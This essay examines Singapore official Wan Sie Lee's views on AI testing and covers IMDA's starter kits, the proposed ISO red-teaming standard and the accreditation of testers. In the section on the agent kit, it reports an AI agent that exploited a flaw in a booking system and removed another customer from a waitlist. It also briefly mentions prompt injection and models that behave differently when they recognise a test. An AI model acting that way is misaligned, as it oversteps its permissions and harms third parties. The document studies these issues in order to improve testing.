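# Wan Sie Lee on the immaturity of the science of AI testing

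## Who is Wan Sie Lee, and what does testing an AI system involve?

Wan Sie Lee (also written Lee Wan Sie; Lee is the family name) is a Singapore government official who works on the governance and safety of artificial intelligence. Lee's best-known position is that the science of testing AI systems is still young, but that trust in AI should still rest on standardised tests. Testing, or evaluation, means giving chosen inputs to an AI model, or to an application built on one, and judging the outputs to measure how well or how safely it behaves.

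### Lee's posts

Lee holds three posts related to AI testing, all listed in *Wan Sie Lee*, a 2026 speaker profile from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Lee is cluster director for AI governance and safety at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for digital industry and media. Lee is also executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA that develops testing tools, and head for policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the government has named to study and test the risks of advanced AI. The institute post covers safety policy, Singapore's research and engineering priorities for AI safety, and partnerships with similar institutes abroad.

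Lee did not take up all three roles at once. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page, *Wan Sie LEE* (2025), already listed Lee's IMDA title in April 2025. Shameek Kundu, a former chief data officer at Standard Chartered Bank, headed the foundation at the time. Kundu was still speaking to the press as executive director at the end of May, as Damazo-Santos (2025) reported in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*. Lee had the job by April 2026. The foundation's publications from before mid-2025 therefore predate Lee's leadership, although Lee worked for its parent agency.

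Before working on AI governance, Lee worked in public-sector technology. *Lee Wan Sie*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions work on national strategies for the digital economy, online government services, and leading IDA Labs, a government unit for technology experiments. An earlier title at IMDA was director for data-driven tech. As a policymaker, Lee is interested in whether a test result is good enough for a company or a regulator to act on.

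### What the three organisations do

IMDA writes Singapore's AI governance frameworks, which are mostly voluntary guidance for companies. It set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 because AI testing technologies were "still nascent and evolving" and it needed outside expertise, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*. The foundation now has more than 200 members. A small group of premier members, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM, Microsoft and IMDA itself, sets the direction of the AI Verify tools. Some of these companies sell the kind of system the tools test, so the foundation has access to people who know the systems well, but the companies also have a say in how others will measure their products. The code is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the tests.

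The Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, became Singapore's designated AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 and works in partnership with IMDA. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA handles baseline policy and relations with other governments, and the two bodies share the technical work. The centre is funded by a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The grant covers digital trust in general, so it doesn't show how much Singapore spends on AI testing. Lee heads policy but does not run the institute. Its co-director is Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive at IMDA, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong*.

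The institute focuses its own testing on how AI systems behave in different languages and cultures, and on agents, which are AI systems that take several steps and use tools to reach a goal with little supervision. It does much of this testing jointly with other countries. For example, it worked with South Korea's institute to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

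The foundation maintains two sets of testing software, for two generations of AI. IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator launched the older one, AI Verify, as a trial version in May 2022 and released its code publicly in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One part of AI Verify is a checklist, organised under 11 principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, where a company records how it governs its system. The other is a toolkit that runs technical tests of fairness (whether the system treats groups of people differently), explainability (whether people can tell what drove a decision) and robustness (whether the output holds up when the input changes slightly).

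Those tests suit traditional AI, meaning models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into classes or predict a number, such as the risk that a borrower defaults. In an early description, *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, IMDA wrote that AI Verify could not test generative AI and that a tested system might still carry risks or biases. IMDA has since extended the checklist to generative AI, but the toolkit's technical tests remain mainly for traditional models.

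Project Moonshot, which the foundation launched in May 2024, fills the gap. It tests large language models, the systems that power chatbots by producing text, and applications built on them. These are harder to test than a loan model, which returns a yes or a no that a tester can compare with a known outcome. A chatbot's answer is free text that may differ each time, so a person or a program has to judge whether it is acceptable.

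### The steps of a test

In January 2026, while Lee was in charge of AI governance at IMDA, the agency published its fullest account of how to test AI systems, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The guide is voluntary and concerns applications more than their underlying models.

A tester begins by identifying the risks that matter for the application. IMDA lists five common ones: wrong or made-up answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts that attackers write to get round the safeguards. Few applications need equal attention to all five. For example, medical staff might use an internal chatbot to summarise patient histories and suggest how urgent a case is. Inaccuracy matters for both tasks, and bias matters for the second because the chatbot might consistently recommend less care for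 some groups. IMDA is less concerned about data leaks here because the public has no access. At this stage the tester also sets a threshold, the score that will count as a pass. Each organisation chooses its own, but IMDA insists that any later change be based on evidence and recorded, so that nobody quietly lowers the threshold to get a pass.

The tester then needs test items, which can come from a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, so different systems can be compared on the same test. In one sample item from the AI Verify Foundation, the system has to judge whether nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is correctly described as Indian (it is Malay). Ready-made benchmarks save work only where they resemble the real use. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as a failure depends too much on the application. Its benchmarks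 for Singapore's general facts and law were still in development when the guide came out.

A case in the same guide illustrates what a tester does instead. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams and false claims. Advai, a British testing company, first tested it with 300 prompts from one public collection of attacks and 100 from another. Advai then added 386 prompts written by hand, because the public collections did not reflect how misinformation looks on WhatsApp.

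IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test items for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. Detecting rare failures takes far more. The agency says it takes roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that looks like a mistake. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of producing a failure, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, which strengthens the agency's conclusion that brute force is hopeless for rare failures.

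This is one reason testers also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave and adapt their approach to its responses. Late in 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had more than 350 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries probe four language models for cultural stereotypes. The models produced biased output in everyday use as well as under attack. Red teaming finds problems that no one thought to include in a benchmark, but two teams rarely try the same things, which makes the results harder to compare.

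A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so running a test once may mislead, and IMDA advises repeating at least some of the items. It also advises looking inside the application. Many chatbots search a store of documents before they answer, and if one retrieves the wrong document but still gives the right answer, testing only the outputs would miss the fault.

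Judging the outputs takes a metric and an evaluator. The metric is what the tester measures, such as the share of wrong answers. The evaluator is the person, program or AI model that decides whether each answer passes. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it cannot handle paraphrase. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often have a second language model mark the answers, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. IMDA warns that these judges may change their verdict from run to run, favour longer answers, or have the same weakness that the test is meant to detect. It wants human experts to check a sample of the marking.

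Finally, the tester interprets the score by comparing it with the threshold, working out how uncertain it is, and reading the failures one by one. An application that is right 99% of the time may still be unfit for use if the other 1% is dangerous. Sometimes a terrible score is due to mistakes by the judge.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about fees, opening hours and vaccinations. The risk is wrong answers, and the clinic decides it can tolerate a failure rate of 3%. Staff write 200 questions in English with an answer key, the chatbot answers them, and a second language model marks the answers. The chatbot fails 4 of the 200, a rate of 2%, so it seems to have passed.

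But the 200 questions are only a sample of what patients might ask. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%. If the clinic repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The clinic's 3% limit is well inside that range, so the result does not show whether the chatbot meets it. With one failure in 50 questions, the score would still be 2%, but the interval would widen to about 0.4% to 10.5%.

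The interval takes the judge's marking as correct. Suppose that the judge catches only half of the real failures and never fails a good answer. Then the 4 failures it reported point to about 8 real ones, the best estimate doubles to 4%, and the chatbot is over the limit. Judges also make the opposite mistake. A short formula covers both:

real failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

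The catch rate is the share of bad answers that the judge fails, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it fails by mistake. The same 4 failures in 200 can then mean quite different things:

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Best estimate of the real failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | about 2% |
| 50% | 2% | about 0% |

In the third row two errors happen to cancel out. In the last, a flawless chatbot would have produced the same score.

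To find out which row it is in, the clinic needs people to re-mark some of the answers, and a small check may not be enough. Suppose the judge missed 4 failures among the 196 answers it passed. A nurse who re-reads 20 of those answers, chosen at random, has about a 65% chance of finding none of the 4, and may well then conclude that the judge is reliable.

The choice of metric can change the result just as much. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 cases the chatbot declined to answer and told the patient to telephone. The judge counted these as passes because they contained nothing false. If the clinic leaves them out, the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5% (4 in 160). If it counts them as failures, because the patient asked a reasonable question and got no answer, the rate is 22% (44 in 200). All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only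 "2%" can't tell which of them it measures.

Finally, suppose that many of the patients write in Malay or Tamil. All 200 questions were in English, so the score is weak evidence about the answers those patients will get, and adding more English questions would not make it stronger. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it covers only the chance variation in drawing questions like the ones in the set. The clinic would need new questions in each language. It would also need to check the judge again, because a model that marks English answers well may mark Tamil ones badly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Canadian counterpart have jointly evaluated how consistently LLM judges mark across languages.

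## What has Lee said about the state of AI testing?

Lee has not said outright in any published transcript or interview that the science of AI testing is immature. The closest statement comes from IMDA, which said in June 2023 that AI testing technologies were "still nascent". Lee's own closest remarks are narrower. In 2021 Lee described standards for AI governance as "still emergent", and in February 2026 Lee told a panel "it's still very, very early days", probably about the reporting of AI incidents. Lee may have said more in recordings, such as a September 2022 podcast interview, AI Asia Pacific Institute's *Wan Sie LEE on the AI Landscape & Governance in Singapore* (2022).

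Most of the other evidence is second-hand, and some of it is only a notice that Lee would speak.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | What it preserves of Lee's views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Interview for a series on women in government technology | Published answers | Lee's own words |
| 19 November 2025 | Panel on technical tests, AI Verify Foundation | Organiser's summary | The questions, without answers |
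| January 2026 | Opening remarks at a foundation event in Singapore | Organiser's summary | A two-sentence paraphrase |
| 17 February 2026 | Session on cross-border AI crises, New Delhi | Organiser's press release | Points credited to no speaker |
| 18 February 2026 | Workshop on unacceptable AI risks, New Delhi | Event listing | Lee's name only |
| 20 February 2026 | Panel on AI standards, New Delhi | Transcript with errors | Lee's own words |
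| 25 March 2026 | Closed roundtable on AI governance, Singapore | Organiser's summary | Points credited to no speaker |
| 21 April 2026 | Panel on gaps in AI standards, Singapore | Organiser's summary | Lee moderated; no views credited |
| May 2026 | Talk at ATxSummit, Singapore | Programme note and organiser's summary | A one-sentence paraphrase and some figures |

Profile pages at the OECD, the IAPP, the AI Standards Hub and the World Economic Forum give Lee's posts but no remarks on testing.

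### The 2021 interview and the 2023 launch

Lee's earliest statement appears in GovInsider's *Lee Wan Sie, Director, Trusted AI and Data, IMDA, Singapore* (2021). Lee described spending the year on a first version of a framework for testing AI, evidently the one that IMDA released as AI Verify in 2022. Lee said that governments were still debating whether to regulate AI, but that the need to be able to test it was the same around the world.

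Asked what to explore next, Lee chose technical tools for AI governance, a field that was "new and constantly growing". Standards were "still emergent", so Lee wanted to collect more test data to help people write them. Product inspectors usually check products against an existing standard, but Lee expected AI testers to begin without one. This fits IMDA's decision to release AI Verify as a trial version, which attracted interest from more than 50 companies.

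The interview took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Lee's only example of a technical tool was software that checks fairness. The interview is good evidence that Lee thought the field was unsettled in 2021, but weak evidence of Lee's views on testing chatbots or agents.

The word "nascent" dates from June 2023, when IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation to bring in outside expertise. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, the launch announcement posted by Microsoft, quotes Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, but not Lee. Lee worked on AI governance at IMDA and may well have agreed, but the statement is the agency's.

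The announcement also shows that AI Verify had technical tests for only three of its 11 principles. For the other eight, which included safety and security, a company could only document its procedures. IMDA said the foundation would extend AI Verify to generative AI "as sciences and technologies for AI testing develop". That phrase is closer than "nascent" to a claim about the science, because it implies that nobody yet knew how to build some of the tests.

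IMDA also used the state of testing to explain its policy on regulation. The announcement summarises a discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the Singapore state investor Temasek. They argued that regulation works only once the technical tools and standards behind it are ready, and that most were still under development. Singapore had no plans for a general AI law at the time. IMDA preferred voluntary guidance, so it had a reason to stress that the tools weren't ready, although AI Verify did have real gaps.

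### From models to applications and agents

In 2025 the foundation moved from testing models to testing the applications that companies build on them. Shameek Kundu, who still ran the foundation, explained the change to Damazo-Santos that May, after a pilot that paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI. He said the "stakes are much higher" when companies move from chatbots and personal productivity to real-life uses. Lee later inherited the programme.

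According to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025), IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July. It also added agents, data leakage and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a document on AI safety research, also lists Lee as one of five writing coordinators. The contributors took part as individuals, so the text is not IMDA policy. Coordinating the writing also does not make Lee the source of any particular sentence.

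The first record of Lee discussing technical tests as head of the foundation is from an event on 19 November 2025, which AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) summarises. More than 100 people who work on AI assurance attended. Lee sat on a panel with the heads of Resaro, Dynamo AI and AIDX Tech, three companies that sell AI testing. One of the questions was "What are the key challenges in AI testing – datasets, metrics, evaluators?", meaning the test items, the measure and the judge. The foundation published the question but none of the answers. The question shows that the organisers considered all three difficult, but not which of them worries Lee, or why.

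In January 2026 Lee opened a foundation event for 220 people, including outside testers, policymakers, researchers and staff from companies that use AI. In the AI Verify Foundation's (2026) paraphrase, Lee emphasised the needs of Southeast Asia and said that AI applications must be tested "in context", taking account of the region's languages, cultures and uses.

One of the projects companies presented that day illustrates the problem. KBTG, the technology arm of a Thai bank, had the firm Vulcan test an internal chatbot in English, Thai, sentences that mix the two, and Thai typed in Latin letters. Employees may write in any of these ways, and a benchmark in standard written Thai would miss most of them.

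That month, IMDA's earlier word also reappeared in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports tests of AI agents that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran with partners abroad. Because of the "nascency of agentic testing", they put less weight on the models' scores than on what they could learn about testing methods. Lee heads policy at the Singapore institute, but the institutes made this statement jointly. A companion paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili.

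### New Delhi, February 2026

Lee took part in three events in New Delhi within four days, around the time of the India AI Impact Summit. On 17 February Lee joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on a panel about how governments should handle AI crises that cross borders. AI Safety Asia (2026) argued in its account of the session that joint testing not only measures models but also builds trust between regulators, who can then compare information quickly in a crisis. This point would be consistent with Lee's work, since Lee's institute runs such joint tests, but the organisers don't attribute it to anyone.

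The next day Lee was due to speak at an invitation-only workshop on "red lines", meaning AI risks that governments would agree are unacceptable everywhere. The workshop built on a public call for "clear and verifiable" red lines, according to the listing by AI Safety Connect (2026). Governments would need some form of testing to verify them, but the listing doesn't include Lee's remarks.

The panel on 20 February is much more useful, because Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) includes a transcript. Lee discussed AI standards with people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Qualcomm, India's standards bureau, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The transcript looks machine-generated. It has "rate teaming" for "red teaming", and "Juan C." where other panellists refer to Lee.

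Lee said that standards set norms and align countries on "what good looks like", which at this stage mostly meant agreeing on common methods and processes. Asked why AI needs standards, Lee proposed three areas for them. Lee put testing first, for both models and applications, because a standard "defines what good testing can look like". The other two were what companies disclose about their systems and how they report or monitor incidents.

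The remark about "very, very early days" comes right after Lee mentions incident reporting, and most naturally refers to that. It could refer to all three areas, since Lee's next sentence mentions finding alignment in "these areas". Quoting it as Lee's verdict on testing would overstate what Lee said. Lee's sentence about the standards community might have been clearer, but it breaks off at "still kind of very…" as the moderator says thank you.

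Later Lee said "we're leading some work" on defining methods for benchmarking and red teaming. Lee hoped that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, would accept the work within a year, but warned from experience that "it takes a while". This is Lee's firmest statement about the state of testing. In early 2026, the basic methods still had no accepted international standard, and Lee wanted the process to go faster.

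Other panellists were blunter about the science, though Lee did not take up their points. Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI said there was not enough measurement science to estimate how accurate, reliable or safe a system is. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said people had been calling the field nascent for years but had no common way to assess whether it still was.

Digital Watch's summary of the panel is less reliable than the transcript. An audience member asked how governments could audit the industry's assurance programmes when they lack the technical skills. According to the summary, Lee replied that certification can help. The transcript shows that Lee never answered the audience member and made the certification remark much earlier, while explaining why companies adopt standards that no law requires. The summary also says Lee aimed to submit the testing work to ISO within a year, but Lee hoped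 it would be accepted by then. Most of Lee's other appearances have no transcript that could reveal such errors.

### Standards and assurance, March to May 2026

Lee joined a closed-door roundtable on 25 March with officials, academics and companies including OpenAI and TikTok. Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports the group's conclusions, including that testing tools let companies build trust through verification instead of legal mandates. This view is close to IMDA's policy, but the institute doesn't identify who said what.

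In April, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, as reported in Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026). According to Marketech APAC's *Singapore proposes new global standard for AI benchmarking red teaming*, it covers benchmarking and red teaming, the two methods Lee had named in New Delhi.

The ISO committee on AI met in Singapore that week, and on 21 April Lee moderated a panel called "Opportunities and Gaps in AI Standards". More than 250 people attended the day's event. Three of the panellists, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, had also sat with Lee in New Delhi. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) says the recurring theme was the need for assurance that keeps pace with AI and remains practical across industries. As moderator, Lee chose or at least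 steered the questions, but they are poor evidence of Lee's own views.

The latest item is a talk at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, in May 2026. The programme note, ATxSG's *Tech Talk*, says that trust cannot rest "on promises alone" and calls for testing both models and agents throughout their lifecycle. It says a credible test must suit the context, be transparent, allow independent verification and receive regular updates. The last condition implies that even a good test goes out of date as systems change. The note is an advertisement for the talk, not a record of it, so these conditions may not be in Lee's wording.

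Afterwards the AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported in one sentence Lee's message that trustworthy AI needs rigorous testing, independent validation and credible assurance. Lee also described the sandbox, which had by then supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The report's remarks about accreditation come from two testing companies whose executives joined Lee on stage.

Neither account of the talk mentions that AI testing is immature. That week the government announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which makes sense only if someone can already tell competent testing from poor testing. IMDA's public message had changed a lot since 2023, when the agency was asking outsiders to help invent the tools.

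### Lee's reasons

Lee's recurring explanation for the immaturity of AI testing is the lack of agreed methods. Lee raised it in 2021, when standards were "still emergent", and again in New Delhi more than four years later. In 2021 Lee also wanted more test data from which to write the standards. Lee didn't return to that point in the New Delhi remarks, but Denise Wong of IMDA made a similar one in May 2026, with a call to turn what testers learn into practical standards.

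Context is the other recurring theme, appearing in both the January 2026 paraphrase and the programme note from May. Needing separate tests for different contexts is not in itself a sign of immaturity. Doctors need separate evidence for children and adults even when they know very well how to run a trial. Testing would be immature in this respect if testers couldn't tell how far a result in English carries over to Thai, but the published remarks don't claim that.

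IMDA's programmes show the change of emphasis from models to applications and agents more clearly than anything Lee said. Lee was already talking about testing companies' "AI solutions" in 2021, and in New Delhi still gave models and applications equal weight. Lee doesn't mention agents in the New Delhi transcript. They first appear in material on Lee in May 2026, in the programme note and the foundation's report.

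Lee's published remarks also leave out most of the technical reasons for doubting a test result, such as small samples, unreliable judges or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. This matters because testers may lack an agreed method, the knowledge of how to test well, or both. If they know how to test well but each do it differently, a standards committee can solve much of the problem, and Lee's hope of an accepted method within a year was reasonable. But if nobody yet knows how to measure, say, the chance that an agent will leak a customer's data, a standard could commit everyone to the same poor measurement. Lee mostly talks about the lack of agreement. The stronger claim that the knowledge is missing comes from Tetruashvily and, on agents, from the institutes' joint paper.

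## Why does Lee rest trust on testing, and what shared methods and research would that need?

Lee has not laid out the whole case for testing in any published remarks, but Lee's comments and the programmes Lee helps to run suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A developer's promise that its AI system is safe does not give other people enough reason to trust it.
2. Test results give those people something to check.
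3. People can compare results only if testers share methods.
4. Today's methods are not good enough, so the field needs research and common standards.

Lee's own words mainly cover the need for shared methods and standards. In New Delhi in February 2026, Lee said a standard "defines what good testing can look like". The first step comes from the advertisement for Lee's May 2026 talk, and its wording may not be Lee's. The second is reconstructed from IMDA's guidance. The call for research comes from IMDA and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Lee helped coordinate.

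Minister Josephine Teo gave a fuller version of the argument in New Delhi on the same day as Lee's panel. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), Teo said that trust in AI agents would need technical tests, standards and independent firms to vouch for the results. Teo said the tests needed "a lot more work" and the standards were at a very early stage. Lee's agency answers to Teo's ministry, so Lee probably shares the argument.

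### Does the argument hold?

Few people would dispute the first step, since a developer gains from sounding confident, but it doesn't by itself show that trust should rest on testing. Teo compared AI with aviation and healthcare, where people have learned to trust the system over time. Airlines earned that trust not only through tests but also because investigators study crashes and regulators can ground an aircraft. Lee may well agree that tests need this kind of support, since Lee also wants standards for reporting AI incidents. But Singapore's AI frameworks are mostly voluntary, so a bad test result doesn't in itself oblige a company to withdraw anything.

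The second step depends on what outsiders can see. IMDA suggests that companies share their AI Verify reports with shareholders, but the company decides whether to do so. It could also run several tests and publish only the best one. Each organisation sets its own threshold, so "passed" means little to a reader who doesn't know the threshold, the questions and how the answers were marked. A full report lets outsiders check the reasoning, but to check the result they would have to rerun the test, which requires access to the system. Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, told the New Delhi session that access is a problem in rich countries too.

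Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the reason for the third step at a standards meeting in April 2026, saying that common standards would lead to "more reproducible and comparable results" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). A result is reproducible if a second tester who repeats the test on the same system gets about the same score. Results are comparable if a given score means the same thing for two different systems. Clear shared instructions do much to make results reproducible. Comparability also requires equally hard questions, equally strict judges and one rule for counting refusals, because the choice of rule can change a failure rate from 2% to 22%. IMDA acknowledges in its January 2026 starter kit that comparing results and thresholds across applications is still future work.

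On the fourth step, IMDA warns in the same guide that even the benchmarks it recommends may have limitations because "the science of AI testing is still evolving". This is about as close as Lee's agency has come to the view associated with Lee. But the warning also weakens the second step, because if the methods are poor, today's results are poor evidence. Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at the government agency Enterprise Singapore, argued at the April meeting that standards can't wait for a market to mature. That is reasonable for procedures, such as what a tester must record and report, which a committee can revise later, but it is riskier for pass marks while nobody can tell from a given score how a system will perform in real use.

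### The proposed standard

Singapore's main attempt at a shared method is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document that ISO is developing with the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards. It covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which take written input and return written output, such as chatbots, summarisation tools and code generators. It does not cover image generators, and the proposal does not mention agents.

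BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. It describes methods for assessing quality and safety as "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them". It aims to define terms, describe good red teaming and its links with benchmarking, and explain how to interpret and document results. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, the most common kind. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. MLCommons, the benchmarking group that was on Lee's New Delhi panel, is contributing to the work.

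The drafters also chose to keep the document qualitative. It will describe what a good assessment must address, but it won't set, for example, a minimum number of prompts. Two testers could both conform to the standard and report a failure rate of 2%, one from 50 prompts and the other from 5,000. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, while the second narrows it to between about 1.6% and 2.4%. If the final text requires testers to report their sample size and uncertainty, readers will at least be able to see the difference.

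Work on the standard had already begun when Techgoondu described it in April 2026 as proposed and not yet confirmed. The Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, records that voting on the new proposal closed (stage 10.60) on 10 June 2025. The German institute's page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists 12 September 2025 as the start of the project. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group. The full committee still had to review the draft, and a vote was still to come. Lee had hoped in February that ISO would accept the work within a year. That schedule is tight if Lee meant the finished document, which seems likely because the project was already under way.

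ISO is preparing a technical specification, not a full international standard. It uses this format when a technology is still developing or when countries aren't ready to agree on a full standard. The format seems right for a field whose methods may soon change, but it also means approval won't show that they are settled.

### Can one method serve every country?

A common test may miss local languages and needs. Vukosi Marivate, an AI researcher at the University of Pretoria and co-founder of the African start-up Lelapa AI, discussed this problem at the session where Teo spoke. The moderator, Madhu Srikumar, described Singapore's aim as "test once and comply globally" and asked how to stop that from excluding poorer countries. The phrase was Srikumar's and did not appear in Teo's speech.

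According to Digital Watch's summary, Marivate criticised Singapore's model and warned that it could overlook local languages and the limited capacity of local policymakers. Marivate is milder in the transcript, calling the question "a hard one" and expecting some high-level safety checks to emerge, which might be what Singapore was aiming for. But a test broad enough to cover everyone would be expensive to build and run, and it wouldn't predict what an individual user gets from a system whose answers vary by chance. Lelapa AI therefore tests for each client's data, uses and operational needs. The remark about policymakers came earlier, in answer to a question about frameworks designed in the US, the UK or Singapore. Marivate said that countries unable to monitor AI systems themselves could end up with rules that don't reflect their values.

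Lee and Marivate hold similar views on this point. Lee stressed in January 2026 that applications need testing "in context", and in the starter kit IMDA rejects a universal pass mark. The proposed standard would also let testers choose their own questions, so testers in Nairobi and Singapore could both follow it without sharing any test items.

Marivate's concern applies better to the tests that companies can get. In January 2026, IMDA's recommended benchmark for harmful content in a Western context was ready to use, but its benchmarks for Singapore and for Southeast Asia were still in development. IMDA named two existing Singaporean datasets as stopgaps, but a small company in a hurry may well use the Western benchmark. Cost is also a barrier. Ifayemi said that one Stanford evaluation had used over 12 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and 19,500 hours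 on specialised chips.

Local tests also make results harder to compare. If a Thai bank and a Kenyan bank each write their own questions, failure rates of 2% and 4% don't show which chatbot is better, because one set of questions may be harder. The banks could add local questions but rank chatbots only on a shared set of translated ones, though translation can also make a question easier or harder. In published remarks, Lee doesn't explain how to trade off comparable results against testing in context.

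### The starter kits

While ISO works on the standard, IMDA's starter kits are Singapore's most detailed shared method. For the January 2026 kit on language-model applications, IMDA drew on a pilot with more than 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, AI Verify Foundation's report on an industry event, paraphrases Lee as calling such exchanges critical to policy work like the kit. Companies' experience makes the guidance practical, but the kit needs evidence from research as well as agreement among practitioners, because a shared method can still be poor.

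IMDA released a second kit, for agents, on 14 October 2026. It consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, as well as the AI Safety Institute, where Lee heads policy (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). At the launch, Ng described an agent that someone in Australia had asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user was closer to getting a place could count this as a success.

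AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps. A tester might apply them to a booking agent as follows (the details are invented):

1. Identify the risks. The tester lists the agent's tools, data and permissions, and the people it could harm. An agent that can change bookings puts other customers at risk as well as its user.
2. Design the tests. The tester builds a copy of the booking system with a full class and a planted weakness, then asks the agent for a place. A good agent joins the waitlist or reports that the class is full.
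3. Analyse the results and logs. The tester looks at the outcome and then at the record of what the agent did on the way: which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. An agent that deletes a stranger's booking fails, even if its user gets the place.
4. Monitor and retest. The company watches the agent after launch and repeats the tests from time to time, especially when the model, the tools or the permissions change.

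The third step is the biggest departure from testing a chatbot. The fourth, monitoring, is less new because IMDA already recommended it in the January kit, though as part of assessing the results. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in New Delhi that monitoring matters more for agents because they plan, chain actions together and adapt over time. This makes it harder to base trust on testing, since a good result from before launch may soon be out of date. Outsiders would also need to see monitoring records, which companies have less reason to publish than a good score.

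### Accrediting the testers

Even with a shared method, a company needs to know whether the tester it hires can apply it. Teo (2026) announced an accreditation programme on 18 May in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* and said that companies ask "who can I trust as a tester?" The AI Verify Foundation, which Lee runs, accredits testing firms, not the AI systems they test.

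The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accreditation. A firm must offer a testing service for generative AI applications, not just a testing product. The foundation checks the specific services the firm claims to provide against guidelines such as IMDA's January starter kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and whether the firm can do what it says. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply.

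The first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, all five were among the seven firms that had expressed early interest. The other two were Advai and Ernst & Young. Ng said that each firm's accreditation covers specific skills, so an accredited firm is not necessarily qualified to test every kind of AI system.

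The foundation is not entirely independent of the firms it assesses. IMDA noted in January that Resaro is one of the premier members that steer the foundation's AI Verify tools. This doesn't show that Resaro had an easier assessment, but buyers have reason to want the foundation to explain how it handles such conflicts of interest.

The published criteria also don't mention a direct check of how well firms find faults. The foundation could give every applicant the same AI application with known faults and count how many faults each firm finds. This would show whether two accredited firms are likely to reach the same verdict, which a review of documents and past work can't establish. Medical laboratories do something similar when they analyse identical samples and compare their answers.

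### Could accreditation make weak tests look strong?

Standards and accreditation may lead people to trust weak tests too much. The foundation judges firms against the starter kit, and IMDA admits that the kit's methods have limits. A firm could follow the kit perfectly and still miss a serious fault, and a buyer who sees an accredited tester and a good score might not check any further.

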